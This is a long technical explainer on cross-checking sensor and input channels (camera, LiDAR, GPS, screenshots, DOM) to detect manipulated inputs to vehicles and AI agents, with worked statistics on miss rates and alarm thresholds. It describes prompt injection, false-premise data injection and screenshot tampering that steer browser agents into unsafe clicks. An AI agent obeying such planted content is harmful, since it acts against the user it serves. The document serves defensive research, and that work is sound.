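# Cross-checking sensory channels to detect manipulated inputs to AI agents

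## What a cross-check compares and what it is meant to catch

Many AI agents receive the same fact about the world by more than one route. A self-driving car can locate a truck with a camera and with a laser scanner, and a program that books flights can read a price from a screenshot of the web page and from the page's code. Cross-checking compares the two readings to detect manipulated inputs. When they differ, one possible reason is that someone has falsified one of them. Engineers and security researchers have applied the idea to vehicles, aircraft, robots, speech systems and software that operates a computer on a person's behalf.

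### Why a false observation matters more to an agent

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent as software that interacts with its environment, receives information and takes self-directed actions towards a goal that someone else has set. The agent observes, decides and acts in a loop, and each action changes what it observes next. In an agent built on a language model, a program prompts the model, carries out the tool call the model selects, and puts the result into the next prompt. A vehicle's loop has more stages. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, traces it from the sensors to perception (what is around the vehicle) and localization (where the vehicle is), then to planning, and finally to the controllers that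 steer and brake.

A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer about a picture, but an agent may act on a misreading before anyone sees it. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a wrong button location, which can trigger a click. The paper calls a claim "action-critical" if changing it from true to false, with the user's instruction and the tool's rules held fixed, changes the correct decision between allowing the action, asking the user and blocking it. The recipient of a payment easily meets this definition, but the colour of the logo on the invoice almost never does. In the paper's audit of 500 tasks, every unsupported action-critical claim caused an unsafe action when the agent had no defence, and 49.6% did when the only defence was a safety instruction in the prompt.

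Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, point out that a misunderstanding that would make a chatbot produce wrong text can make a robot collide with something or injure someone. But Zhang, Luo and colleagues stress that a sensor error does harm only if it survives later stages of processing and changes what the vehicle does. Tracking software, for instance, tolerates an object that briefly drops out of view. So a cross-check only needs to catch the false inputs that would change an action.

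### Channels, fusion and the cross-check

A *channel* is one route by which information about the world reaches an agent, such as a camera, a microphone or a page's code. A *modality* is the kind of data a channel carries, such as image, sound, text or distance. For example, a car with two forward cameras has two channels but one modality.

*Sensor fusion* combines several channels into one estimate, while a *cross-check* compares them and raises an alarm when they disagree. Suppose a car's satellite receiver places it 130 metres past a junction and its motion sensors place it 100 metres past. A simple fusion takes a weighted average, which is 115 metres if the weights are equal. Neither channel reported that position, and the average alone does not show that they disagreed. A cross-check computes the *residual*, the difference between what one channel reports and what another predicts, and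 compares it with a threshold. Here the residual is 30 metres. Many systems do both, but a system that fuses its channels does not necessarily cross-check them.

Fusion gives some protection. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that an attacker who erases an object from the LiDAR data may fail because the camera still detects it, but they also describe an attack that targeted only the LiDAR and still dominated the fused result. The extent of the protection is unclear because researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 object-detection and localization attacks in the survey against a system with fusion. The evidence on multimodal models, which take in several modalities at once, is less encouraging. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attack on a single modality can mislead such a model even though the other modalities still carry the right information. Training on clean data does not seem to fix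 this. A plausible reason is that a model whose training inputs always agreed has had little chance to learn what a conflict means.

### How the main sensors measure the world

A camera focuses light through a lens onto a light-sensitive surface, as *Real-Time Hybrid Multi-Sensor Fusion Framework for Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* explains. This produces a dense, flat image, rich in colour and texture, from which software has to infer depth. LiDAR measures depth directly. It sends out laser pulses, times their reflections, and multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of light to get the distance. It records no colour, and *A Review of Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* describes its output as sparse but highly accurate points in three dimensions.

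Radar does something similar with radio waves, at lower resolution but with more tolerance for rain and fog. Most sensors obtain speed by comparing two readings, but only radar measures it from the Doppler effect, the shift in a wave's frequency when the reflecting object approaches or recedes, as *Stabilization and Validation of 3D Object Position Using Multimodal Sensor Fusion* explains.

Satellite positioning and inertial sensors measure the vehicle's own position and motion. A satellite receiver, such as a GPS unit, compares the arrival times of signals from several satellites and computes the position that fits them all. Inertial sensors need no outside signal. Accelerometers measure changes in velocity, gyroscopes measure rotation, and software adds up these measurements to estimate the vehicle's path. A constant error *b* in measured acceleration therefore grows into a position error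 of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds, so an error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the estimated position 18 metres off after one minute.

Two channels can check each other only on something they both measure. For example, a camera and a LiDAR can both locate a truck, but a LiDAR cannot confirm that a traffic light is red.

### Three arrangements that people confuse

The word "cross-check" suggests two independent witnesses. Some systems have them and some do not.

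The clearest case is a comparison of two sensors that observe the same scene by different physical means. This protects the agent only if an attacker cannot falsify both at once. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) states this assumption for its system, which compares the radio messages that vehicles exchange with what the car's own sensors detect. The assumption holds if an attacker only forges satellite signals, because the LiDAR and radar returns are unaltered, but it fails if the attacker also tampers with the car's sensors.

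A computer-using agent more often has two representations of one source. It may receive a screenshot of a web page along with the DOM (document object model), which is the browser's structured record of the page's elements, or the accessibility tree, a description of the page made for screen readers. Comparing them can reveal that the page's appearance and structure differ, but it can't reveal a lie that the page's author told consistently, because the author influences all of them. Comparison can also help when the falsification happens after the page has loaded. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which the attacker had compromised the agent's software and controlled the screenshot on its way to the model. The model chose a button that appeared to acknowledge an alert, but the click reset credentials instead. The page itself had not changed, so a record of its structure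 would have contradicted the screenshot if that record had reached the check by a route the attacker didn't control.

In the weakest cross-check, two models read the same signal. For example, an agent might run a text-recognition program on the same screenshot its main model reads. If the readings differ, at least one model has misread the image. But if the screenshot itself is false, both models can read it correctly and agree on the false content, because both readings come from a single channel.

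### Spoofing, adversarial perturbation and deceptive content

*Spoofing* feeds a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. Li and colleagues add that the signal must be physically plausible, which separates spoofing from jamming, where the attacker drowns out the real signal. An attacker can spoof LiDAR with light that passes for a reflection, a satellite receiver with a counterfeit broadcast, and an inertial sensor with certain sounds that it can register as movement. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list many limits of published attacks. For example, satellite spoofing is often accurate only to within metres, and faking an object less than five metres from a modern LiDAR remains difficult.

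An *adversarial perturbation* is a calculated change an attacker makes to the input, such as a sticker on a road sign, that causes a model to misinterpret it. The sensor still works properly. Because the error arises in the model's interpretation, checking the same image with a different model may catch it.

With *deceptive content*, the sensor works and the model reads the input accurately, but the input is meant to mislead. The best-known form is *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in a web page, email or document redirect what the agent does. It works because an agent's prompt mixes text from a trusted party with text from strangers. Zhang, Zheng and Yang distinguish an "instruction path", where the agent obeys a planted command, from a "false-precondition path", where it accepts a planted falsehood (that a page belongs to an official site, say) and then does what would be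 sensible if that were true. A filter that searches for commands misses the second kind because it need not contain any. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) showed that an attacker could use false data that agents treated as trustworthy to steer the clicks of three real products: Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser.

Researchers at Google DeepMind liken manipulated web content to manipulated traffic signs, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. In both cases, the attacker changes the agent's surroundings rather than the agent. A cross-check can detect such a change only if it makes two channels diverge. An instruction injected into a part of the page that the browser never displays appears in the code but not in the screenshot, so comparing the two can reveal it. If the same instruction is in visible text, it appears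 in both and the check misses it.

### A pedestrian whom only the camera detects

A car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. Its camera software reports a pedestrian 60 metres ahead, but its LiDAR detects nothing there. The car will reach the spot in a little over four seconds.

Someone may have manipulated either the camera's input or the LiDAR. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list published attacks in which printed patterns or infrared light made camera software detect objects that did not exist, and others that made real objects vanish from LiDAR data.

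Sensors can produce misleading data without an attack. Cameras become less reliable in low light, glare and bad weather, as *Exploring the Unseen* notes, and software working from a poor image can mistake a shadow for a person. For LiDAR, *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* lists severe problems with weather and difficulty with reflective objects.

Both sensors may also be working properly, with only one able to detect what is there. LiDAR points are sparse, so a child half hidden behind a parked car may return too few to count as an object. Other pairs of sensors have the same problem. Radar can detect a vehicle that a truck hides from the camera, because radio waves pass underneath the truck.

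| Explanation | Which channel is at fault | Is a person there? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone manipulated the camera's input | Camera | No |
| Someone manipulated the LiDAR's input | LiDAR | Yes |
| One sensor or its software failed honestly | Either | Yes, if the LiDAR failed; no, if the camera did |
| Only the camera can detect this object | Neither | Yes |

The disagreement alone does not show which of these explanations is correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation, given the disagreement, is proportional to how common the explanation is multiplied by how likely it is to produce the disagreement. Each of the four, as described here, would produce exactly this pair of readings, so the second factor is close to 1 for all of them. Their relative probabilities therefore depend on how common each one is, and the two readings contain no information about that. Past driving records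 might supply an estimate, which would probably favour an explanation that involves no attack, since attacks on cars are rare. But an attacker chooses the time and place, so past frequency is a poor guide to this case.

An alarm therefore shows that the two channels conflict, but not why. If the car treated every conflict as a camera attack, it would drive on, and in some of these cases there is a person in the road. Braking hard every time would protect that person, but it would also let anyone who can fool the camera stop the car at will. To tell the explanations apart, the car needs evidence from outside the pair, such as a radar return from the same spot or a weather reading. It also needs a rule for what to do in the meantime. Agreement between the channels would not prove them right either, because a common cause can make both wrong at once.

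## Choosing channels that one attacker cannot easily reach together

A cross-check fails if an attacker can falsify both channels, so designers have to start by considering which channels an attacker can reach.

### Listing who can write to each channel

For every channel, the designer needs to know who can change what it reports, what physical access that takes, and what the channel depends on upstream. The table gives rough answers for some common channels. Its vehicle entries follow the survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues. Its web entries assume the same attacker as Zhang, Zheng and Yang, one who controls part of what the agent observes but not the user's instruction or the agent's tools.

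| Channel | Who can write to it | Access needed | Upstream dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Anyone who can put a pattern, an object or a light in its view | A place in the scene | Lighting; sometimes a stabiliser that sound can disturb |
| LiDAR | Anyone who can send it false reflections or place an object in the scene | A line of sight to the sensor, or a place in the scene | The vehicle's estimate of its own motion, which software uses to correct the points |
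| Radar | Anyone who can imitate its signal or place a special reflector | Close enough for a strong signal | The vehicle's own position, when software puts detections on a map |
| Satellite receiver | Anyone who can broadcast counterfeit signals | Radio range | Satellite broadcasts |
| Inertial sensors | Anyone who can direct sound or electromagnetic interference at them | Very close, with precise alignment | None, unless the unit takes satellite corrections |
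| Screenshot | The page's author, or whoever controls the software that delivers it | None | The page's code |
| DOM and accessibility tree | The page's author | None | The page's code |
| Page origin reported by the browser | Whoever controls the browser or operating system | Control of the user's machine | The browser and operating system |

A satellite receiver and a self-contained inertial unit make a good pair because a fake satellite signal doesn't affect the unit's gyroscope, and an attacker broadcasting from a distance is too far away to attack the gyroscope as well. Comparing a screenshot with the DOM offers little protection against a malicious website, because the site's author controls both.

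Camera and LiDAR are harder to classify. An attacker can aim false reflections at the LiDAR without changing the camera image, but an object left in the road is in view of both sensors. So it makes little sense to call two channels independent without specifying what the attacker can do.

### When miss rates multiply

Suppose an agent accepts a claim only if it passes two checks. The first misses a manipulation with probability *e*₁ and the second with probability *e*₂. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one check doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both miss with probability *e*₁*e*₂. Two such checks that each miss 5% of manipulations would together miss 0.25%.

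Zhang, Zheng and Yang state a version of this for agents that use several verifiers, programs that each inspect one channel and certify or refuse a claim. Verifier *i* wrongly certifies an unsupported claim with probability *ε*ᵢ. They call this a false positive, but for a cross-check it is a miss, because a false claim gets through. They state in Proposition 2 that, under pairwise independence, the probability that all the verifiers wrongly certify the claim is at most the product of the *ε*ᵢ. Only verifiers that give a verdict on that claim count. If two of three verifiers have nothing to report about a payment's recipient, nothing corroborates the third.

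Zhang, Zheng and Yang caution that multiplying the channels' miss rates gives too optimistic an estimate when the channels aren't independent, as when an attacker controls both the DOM and the screenshot. The calculation no longer applies if one attacker controls the DOM, the displayed pixels, the accessibility tree and the origin metadata together. The researchers conclude that each channel must be hard to fool by itself. Even if two checks are independent, combining them doesn't help against an attack that beats each one every time, because the combined miss rate is 1 × 1 = 1.

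Multiplying the miss rates of two verifiers requires only pairwise independence, but with three or more it requires *mutual* independence, meaning that whether any group of checks misses has no bearing on whether the others do. Suppose three checks each miss 5% of manipulations, with one manipulation in 400 fooling all three and every other miss affecting a single check. Any two checks then miss together one time in 400, as pairwise independence requires. But all three also miss together one time in 400, not the one in 8,000 given by the product, so adding the third check to the other two catches no more manipulations.

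Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for two checks when independence fails. They studied pairs of language models that both accept the same false claim, but the algebra holds for any two checks. The probability that both miss is

*e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. At *ρ* = 0 only the product remains. Whatever the correlation, the joint rate can't exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, and it reaches that ceiling when the weaker check misses everything the better one misses. In their example, checks with miss rates of 10% and 5% miss together 0.5% of the time if they are independent and up to 5% if they are not. That is a tenfold range with no change in how good either check is alone, so testing each check separately can't show where in the range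 a system lies.

### Why a little joint control outweighs good checks

Return to the two checks with 5% miss rates, and suppose that in 20% of attacks the attacker controls both channels and makes them support the same falsehood. Both checks then miss every one of those attacks. In the other 80% they miss independently, as before. The overall miss rate is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.202,

or about 20.2%, some eighty times the 0.25% that the product promised.

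Suppose an attacker controls both channels in 20% of attacks and always escapes detection in those cases. In the other attacks, each channel's check independently misses 5% of manipulations. Overall, 20.2% of attacks go undetected. Cutting each miss rate to 1% lowers that only to 20.0%, while halving the share of attacks with joint control lowers it to 10.2%. Even if the attacker controls both channels in only one attack in 400, the overall miss rate is about 0.5%, double the 0.25% expected if the checks always failed independently.

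The formula from Gorbett and colleagues applies to this example. Across all attacks, each check now misses 24%, which is the 20% it can't catch plus 5% of the rest. The product of the two miss rates is 5.8%, and a correlation of about 0.79 accounts for the remaining 14.4 percentage points of the joint miss rate. Gorbett and colleagues also define *coverage* as the share of the better check's misses that a second check exposes by disagreeing. Coverage is 95% without joint control and about 16% with joint control in a fifth of attacks.

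The 20% is an invented number, and a real one would be hard to estimate because the share of attacks with joint control depends on what attackers choose to do. An attacker who knows about the cross-check has every reason to go after both channels if that is practical. When a computer-using agent compares only a screenshot and a DOM, a dishonest website controls both from the start, so the figure is close to 100%. For a satellite receiver and a self-contained inertial unit, it may be very small. It is therefore safer to ask how hard it would be for an attacker to control both channels than how often attackers have done so.

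A cross-check catches random errors more easily than coordinated manipulation. If two programs independently misread a price, they will often misread it as different prices, and the comparison still raises an alarm. The product of their error rates therefore overestimates how often an error gets through. A yes-or-no claim has only one wrong answer, so the product applies directly.

### Where shared dependence comes from

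Two channels have a *shared dependence* when a common cause can make both fail together. The simplest such cause is a single object that every sensor observes. In their survey, Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe published attacks in which one object made both camera and LiDAR software fail to detect it. The attacker tampered with neither sensor, and both measured the object accurately, but the software misinterpreted both measurements. Using sensors that work by different physical means protects well against a forged signal, but much less against an object built to mislead the software behind each sensor. Sound can be another common cause, since acoustic interference with inertial sensors can also disrupt a camera's stabiliser and blur its images, according to the same survey.

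When several channels on a web page are manipulated together, the cause is usually the page's author, who controls the code behind them. Checking a fourth or fifth rendering of the same code would therefore add little protection.

Dependence on an upstream signal is harder to notice, because the instruments can look separate. The best-documented cases are in aircraft. The *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup*, available from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, describes what happens when a spoofed GPS receiver passes its false position to other systems. Older inertial units take no GPS input in flight, so spoofing affects them only if the crew aligned them on the ground with an already false position. Many units from about 2010 onwards are hybrids that use GPS to correct their drift, so checking GPS against the hybrid position may partly compare the false signal with itself. Hybrid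 units also compute a purely inertial position, which drifts but isn't affected by the spoofing. The same unit can therefore supply both a compromised channel and a usable one, and a designer who lists only units would miss the difference.

The dependence can also exclude a channel that is still accurate. A flight management computer can work out its position from ground radio beacons, using a database of their locations. If false GPS signals have given it the wrong position, it may reject genuine beacons as too far away to be believable, which removes their accurate signals from the comparison. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the US aviation regulator's guidance lists automatic tuning of such radio aids among the functions that interference with satellite signals can degrade.

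Some of these links are indirect. The workgroup reports that certain weather radars use GPS data to filter out echoes from the ground, but get it from the terrain-warning system rather than from the receiver, so checking only for a connection between the radar and the GPS receiver would miss the dependence. The terrain-warning system's basic mode measures height with a radio altimeter and is immune to GPS spoofing, while its enhanced mode compares the aircraft's computed position with a terrain database and is severely affected. Channels that share GPS can also fail together without an attacker. FAA (2016) slides from the same US regulator describe badly installed devices that rebroadcast GPS signals and spoof aircraft, and mention false ground-proximity warnings from one such case in May 2010.

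Adding satellites doesn't remove the dependence. A receiver's self-check compares satellite signals with one another, so it can't detect an attack that forges them all consistently. The workgroup expects extra frequencies and satellite constellations to give only very short-term protection, since spoofers can change their settings to cover them.

Cars have a similar hidden link between sensors. Software uses satellite positions to correct the distortion that a car's motion introduces into LiDAR data, so in principle a false position can corrupt the LiDAR data too. Zhang, Luo and colleagues doubt that the published attack of this kind is practical, because it assumed that the attacker could see the victim's LiDAR data. But the corrected LiDAR data still depends on satellite positions, and object detection, motion prediction and planning all rely on the vehicle's estimate of where it is.

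### Models that make the same mistakes

When models do the checking, shared training can correlate their errors even if the channels are separate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

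Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of votes, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and *r* = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more similar judges can't raise it above 1/*r*, about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

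*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, more often share wrong answers. On one benchmark, a Llama model that reads images and a related text-only Llama model gave the same answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong, so a text model may be a poor check on a related image-reading model. Using models from different developers may help, but the study also found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even across developers.

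Gorbett and colleagues measured how much pairing models from different families helps, using 15 open models and small classifiers that judge claims from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, cross-family pairing lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than the choice of family. Under the formula, a less correlated partner that makes more mistakes of its own can leave the joint miss rate unchanged. It is therefore better to measure how often two models fail together than to infer it from their makers' names.

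These experiments used honest text, so the correlations they measured may understate the problem, since an attacker can search for inputs that fool both models. With images, this is easier when the models share a vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers the language model can use. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that an attacker who prepares a manipulated image against an open model can use it against any system with the same encoder. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that different encoders give weight to different regions of an image, so a perturbation made for one may not affect another. Two products with different names can contain the same encoder, so their component lists are a better guide to independence than their brands.

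### Trust roots

A *trust root* is a source of evidence that the attacker is assumed unable to write to. Zhang, Zheng and Yang use three: the user's instruction, the origin that the browser or operating system reports for a page, and allowlists (lists of approved sites or recipients) maintained outside the page. A fraudulent site can copy a bank's logo, wording and page structure, but it can't make an uncompromised browser report the bank's domain as its origin, and it can't add itself to an allowlist it can't access.

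One such channel may reduce missed manipulations more than several that the attacker can reach. In the earlier 20.2% example, adding a third check with a 5% miss rate on a channel that the same attacker also controls lowers the total miss rate only to 20.0%. A check based on a trust root can be worse in ordinary use, missing 10% of manipulations, and still catch more by itself than those three checks together, provided that controlling the other channels doesn't help the attacker fool it. Adding it to the original pair lowers the total to 0.202 × 0.1, or about 2%, if its misses are independent of theirs.

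Vehicles also have channels that some attackers cannot easily reach. Someone who can only broadcast radio signals cannot alter a purely inertial position estimate, and someone who can only place stickers cannot alter a stored map. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that attacks which hide a traffic sign from the camera depend on the car having no map data that would contradict the camera.

A root is evidence only for the facts it records. The browser's origin report shows which site served a page, but not whether the price on it is accurate. The user's instruction shows what the user asked for, but users can be deceived too. Zhang, Zheng and Yang tested this with six tasks in which the user's own request named a plausible but untrusted domain, such as a lookalike billing site. A language model acting as a judge approved four of the six actions on the grounds that they matched what the user wanted.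 An allowlist kept outside the page stopped all six because the domains were not on it. An allowlist may also omit legitimate sites. In the paper's browser test, the agent stopped to ask the user about 5 of 35 harmless actions because it couldn't verify the destination.

A root also stops being one if the attacker controls the path from it to the check. If malicious software on the user's machine can replace both the screenshot and the reported origin, they belong in the same row of the designer's table.

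## Making two channels comparable and setting the alarm threshold

A camera produces pixels and a LiDAR produces points, so a program cannot directly subtract one from the other. The designer of a cross-check has to convert both channels into the same quantity, for the same moment and in the same frame of reference. The designer must then decide how much disagreement to tolerate, because the channels never agree exactly, even when nobody has manipulated their inputs.

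### Common quantities

For objects on a road, the two channels are often compared using boxes in the camera image. Software finds a three-dimensional box around an object in the LiDAR data, projects it into the image, and compares it with the camera software's box. The usual score is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is shifted sideways by half its width, they share 5,000 of the 15,000 pixels they cover, for a score of 0.33.

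*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes fusion systems that pair a LiDAR box with a camera box when their IoU exceeds a threshold. An unpaired box doesn't necessarily raise an alarm. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026) come closer to a cross-check in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*. They compared each box from a LiDAR detector with the objects a separate model found in the camera images, using an IoU threshold of 0.25, and classed the box as confirmed, contradicted or unwitnessed. Lowering the detector's confidence in poorly supported boxes raised its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.596 to 0.630.

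The researchers aimed for accuracy, and their figures suggest that an alarm for every unmatched box would be a nuisance. The camera model found and correctly named 84% of the objects in range, so about one real object in six would have no match. The researchers also had to choose object names carefully, because when they asked the model for each "person", it outlined people on billboards too. They switched to "pedestrian".

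Projection discards depth, so two boxes can overlap perfectly even if the channels put the object at different distances. To catch that, the check has to compare positions in metres, either two measured positions or one measured position and a prediction from the other channel. Converting a channel's data for this comparison may rely on an assumption that doesn't hold. In an example from the documentation for PX4, a drone autopilot, a drone climbs a slope while staying at a constant height above the ground. Its accelerometers detect the climb but its downward-facing range finder doesn't, so the software may reject the range finder's data even though both sensors are working.

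For speech, a check can compare two transcripts. The *word error rate* is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. The *character error rate* does the same with characters. Changing "do not open the door" to "do now open the door" turns a prohibition into a request, but the word error rate is only 20% and the character error rate 5%. Dropping "please" from a harmless five-word request also gives a word error rate of 20%. A low error rate doesn't guarantee that the transcripts agree on the word that matters.

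Images and sentences have no unit in common, but a model can turn each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that related content gets similar lists. The check can then measure the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. A cosine near 1 means that the contents are related, but they may still disagree, as "the gate is open" and "the gate is closed" do.

A check on a page element can use yes/no tests. Zhang, Zheng and Yang require three facts before a click: the element exists at that location, it matches the task, and its source is safe. A yes/no fact has no residual to measure, so the designer works with each verifier's miss rate instead. For facts about where content came from, their system accepts a claim only if at least one verifier reports a trusted origin and none reports an untrusted one. When they replaced perfect evidence with the output of real page-reading software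 on 500 test assets, 117 decisions became more cautious and none became more permissive.

### Aligning time and space

Two accurate sensors will give different positions for a moving object if they measure it at different times. A LiDAR that rotates 20 times a second, like the one that recorded the driving data Deniz and Koçyiğit used, takes 50 milliseconds per turn. A car approaching at 100 kilometres an hour moves 1.4 metres in that time.

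*A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes software that pairs detections only if their timestamps differ by less than a set maximum. A smaller maximum reduces the timing error but leaves fewer pairs to compare. PX4 corrects for the delay instead. It stores each sensor's readings in a buffer and calculates its main estimate for a slightly earlier time, so it can compare each reading with the prediction for the moment the sensor took it.

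Aligning the channels in space requires calibration. To project a LiDAR point into an image, the racing software needs the LiDAR's position and rotation relative to the camera (the *extrinsic* parameters), the camera's own geometry, such as its focal length (the *intrinsic* parameters), and a correction for lens distortion. It also removes points on the ground, points higher than about three metres, and points on the car itself, because these could fall inside another object's box.

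Small errors in rotation matter most for distant objects. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a half-degree error moves a projected box about 9 pixels sideways. A pedestrian 60 centimetres wide fills 60 pixels at a distance of 10 metres, so the shifted box still has an IoU of about 0.75 with the correct one. At 60 metres the same pedestrian is only 10 pixels wide, and the IoU falls to about 0.07. A bumped camera bracket could therefore make every distant pedestrian look like a manipulated input.

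### The normalised residual test

Suppose two channels measure the same distance, with independent errors that average zero and have variances *σ*₁² and *σ*₂². Subtracting one reading from the other cancels the true distance and leaves only the difference between the errors. The variances of independent errors add, even when the errors are subtracted, so this difference has variance *σ*₁² + *σ*₂². Dividing the squared difference by its variance gives the test statistic:

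*z* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)² / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²).

If the errors follow a normal distribution and neither channel has been manipulated, *z* follows a *chi-square distribution* with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. In that case *z* averages 1 and exceeds 6.63 in 1% of comparisons and 10.83 in 0.1%, so the threshold determines the false alarm rate.

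A camera estimates that a car is 40 metres away, with a standard deviation of 2.0 metres, and a radar estimates 46 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The squared difference is 36 and the variances sum to 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, so their ratio, *z*, is about 8.5. The check raises an alarm at the 1% threshold but not at the 0.1% threshold, and the sensors' properties don't determine which threshold to use.

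At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a system that makes ten comparisons a second, or 36,000 an hour, would raise about 36 false alarms an hour. At 1%, it would raise about 360. But the 0.1% setting misses more attacks, because it raises an alarm only when the channels disagree by more than 6.8 metres, compared with 5.3 metres at the 1% setting. If an attacker shifts the radar reading by 6 metres, the measured disagreement will vary around that value because of random error, and a single comparison will miss the attack 65% of the time at the 0.1% setting and 37% of the time at the 1% setting.

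These rates hold only if the standard deviations are right. If the camera's true standard deviation is 3 metres and the designer assumed 2, a threshold set for a 0.1% false alarm rate gives a rate of 2.6%, or more than 900 false alarms an hour. Overstating the standard deviations causes fewer false alarms but lets larger manipulations pass.

Designers can avoid some of these assumptions by setting the threshold from attack-free data. This is also the practical option for word error rates and embedding similarities, which have no standard error distribution. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) used simulated drone flights to set a threshold with a target false alarm rate of 5%. The detector gave a false alarm on 1 of the 10 flights left out of the calibration, which is double the target rate, but ten flights are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

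### Innovations in a Kalman filter

Vehicles often apply the test to a running estimate rather than to a pair of raw readings. A *Kalman filter* predicts the next sensor reading from its current estimate of the vehicle's position and motion, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading. Engineers call the residual the *innovation*. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) gives the innovation's variance as the sum of the prediction's variance and the sensor's. The filter calculates the prediction's variance as it runs.

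This matters because the same residual can be alarming or ordinary, depending on how uncertain the estimates are. In the car example, the satellite receiver places the car 130 metres past a junction, while the motion sensors place it at 100. Suppose the receiver's standard deviation is 5 metres. If the motion estimate is fresh and has a standard deviation of 3 metres, *z* is 900/34, or about 26, which is far above either threshold. After a long stretch without a correction, the motion estimate's standard deviation might be 12 metres. Then *z* is 900/169, or about 5.3, and the same 30-metre gap raises no alarm even at the 1% setting.

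To test several quantities together, Murguia and Ruths use *z* = *r*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*r*, where *r* lists the residuals and the matrix *Σ* holds their variances and covariances. The threshold rises with the number of quantities, which sets the degrees of freedom. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) applies the test to a simulated drone. Its threshold is 7.81 for a LiDAR that measures three position coordinates and 12.59 for a satellite receiver that also measures three velocities. Both thresholds give a 5% false alarm rate, which would mean about 1,800 false alarms an hour from each sensor at the simulation's ten steps a second.

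Cline, Macaranas and Farzan (2026), in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, detect faults by comparing a robot's measured progress on a task with its predicted progress. They tune their filter on fault-free runs until the test statistic averages close to 1, as it should for a single quantity. When measurements stop arriving, the prediction becomes less certain, and past a set limit the detector stops declaring new faults, which avoids unfounded alarms but leaves the robot unmonitored.

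Autopilots use the test routinely. PX4 applies it to every kind of observation, and the user can set the limit for each kind in standard deviations. A limit of three standard deviations equals a threshold of 9 on *z*, which normally distributed errors exceed 0.27% of the time without manipulation. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* documentation describes a ratio that exceeds 1 when the filter rejects a reading and typically stays below 0.3 in flight with good sensors.

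The filter may reject a sensor that is correct. PX4's documentation describes how strong vibration can corrupt the inertial height estimate so much that the filter rejects an accurate barometer. The filter also adjusts its estimate towards every reading it accepts, so its later predictions partly depend on the sensor being tested. Slow-drift attacks exploit this dependence.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

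A common way to reduce false alarms is to act only after several consecutive comparisons exceed the threshold. Cline and colleagues note that if errors in unmanipulated inputs are independent from one comparison to the next, requiring *K* in a row cuts the false alarm rate from *α* to roughly *α*^*K* but delays the alarm by at least *K* − 1 samples. At the 1% threshold, requiring three in a row lowers the false alarm rate to one in a million. With ten comparisons a second, the expected number of false alarms falls from 360 an hour to about one every 28 hours.

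Requiring three alarms in a row adds at least 0.2 seconds of delay, but a real attack will usually take longer to catch because random error sometimes interrupts the run. With the steady 6-metre shift, getting three alarms in a row takes about eight comparisons on average, or 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 11 metres.

The gain also depends heavily on whether errors in successive comparisons are independent. Camera images a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so if the software misjudges a distance in one, it may well misjudge it in the next. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, three in a row occur in 0.25% of comparisons instead of 0.0001%, or about 90 times an hour.

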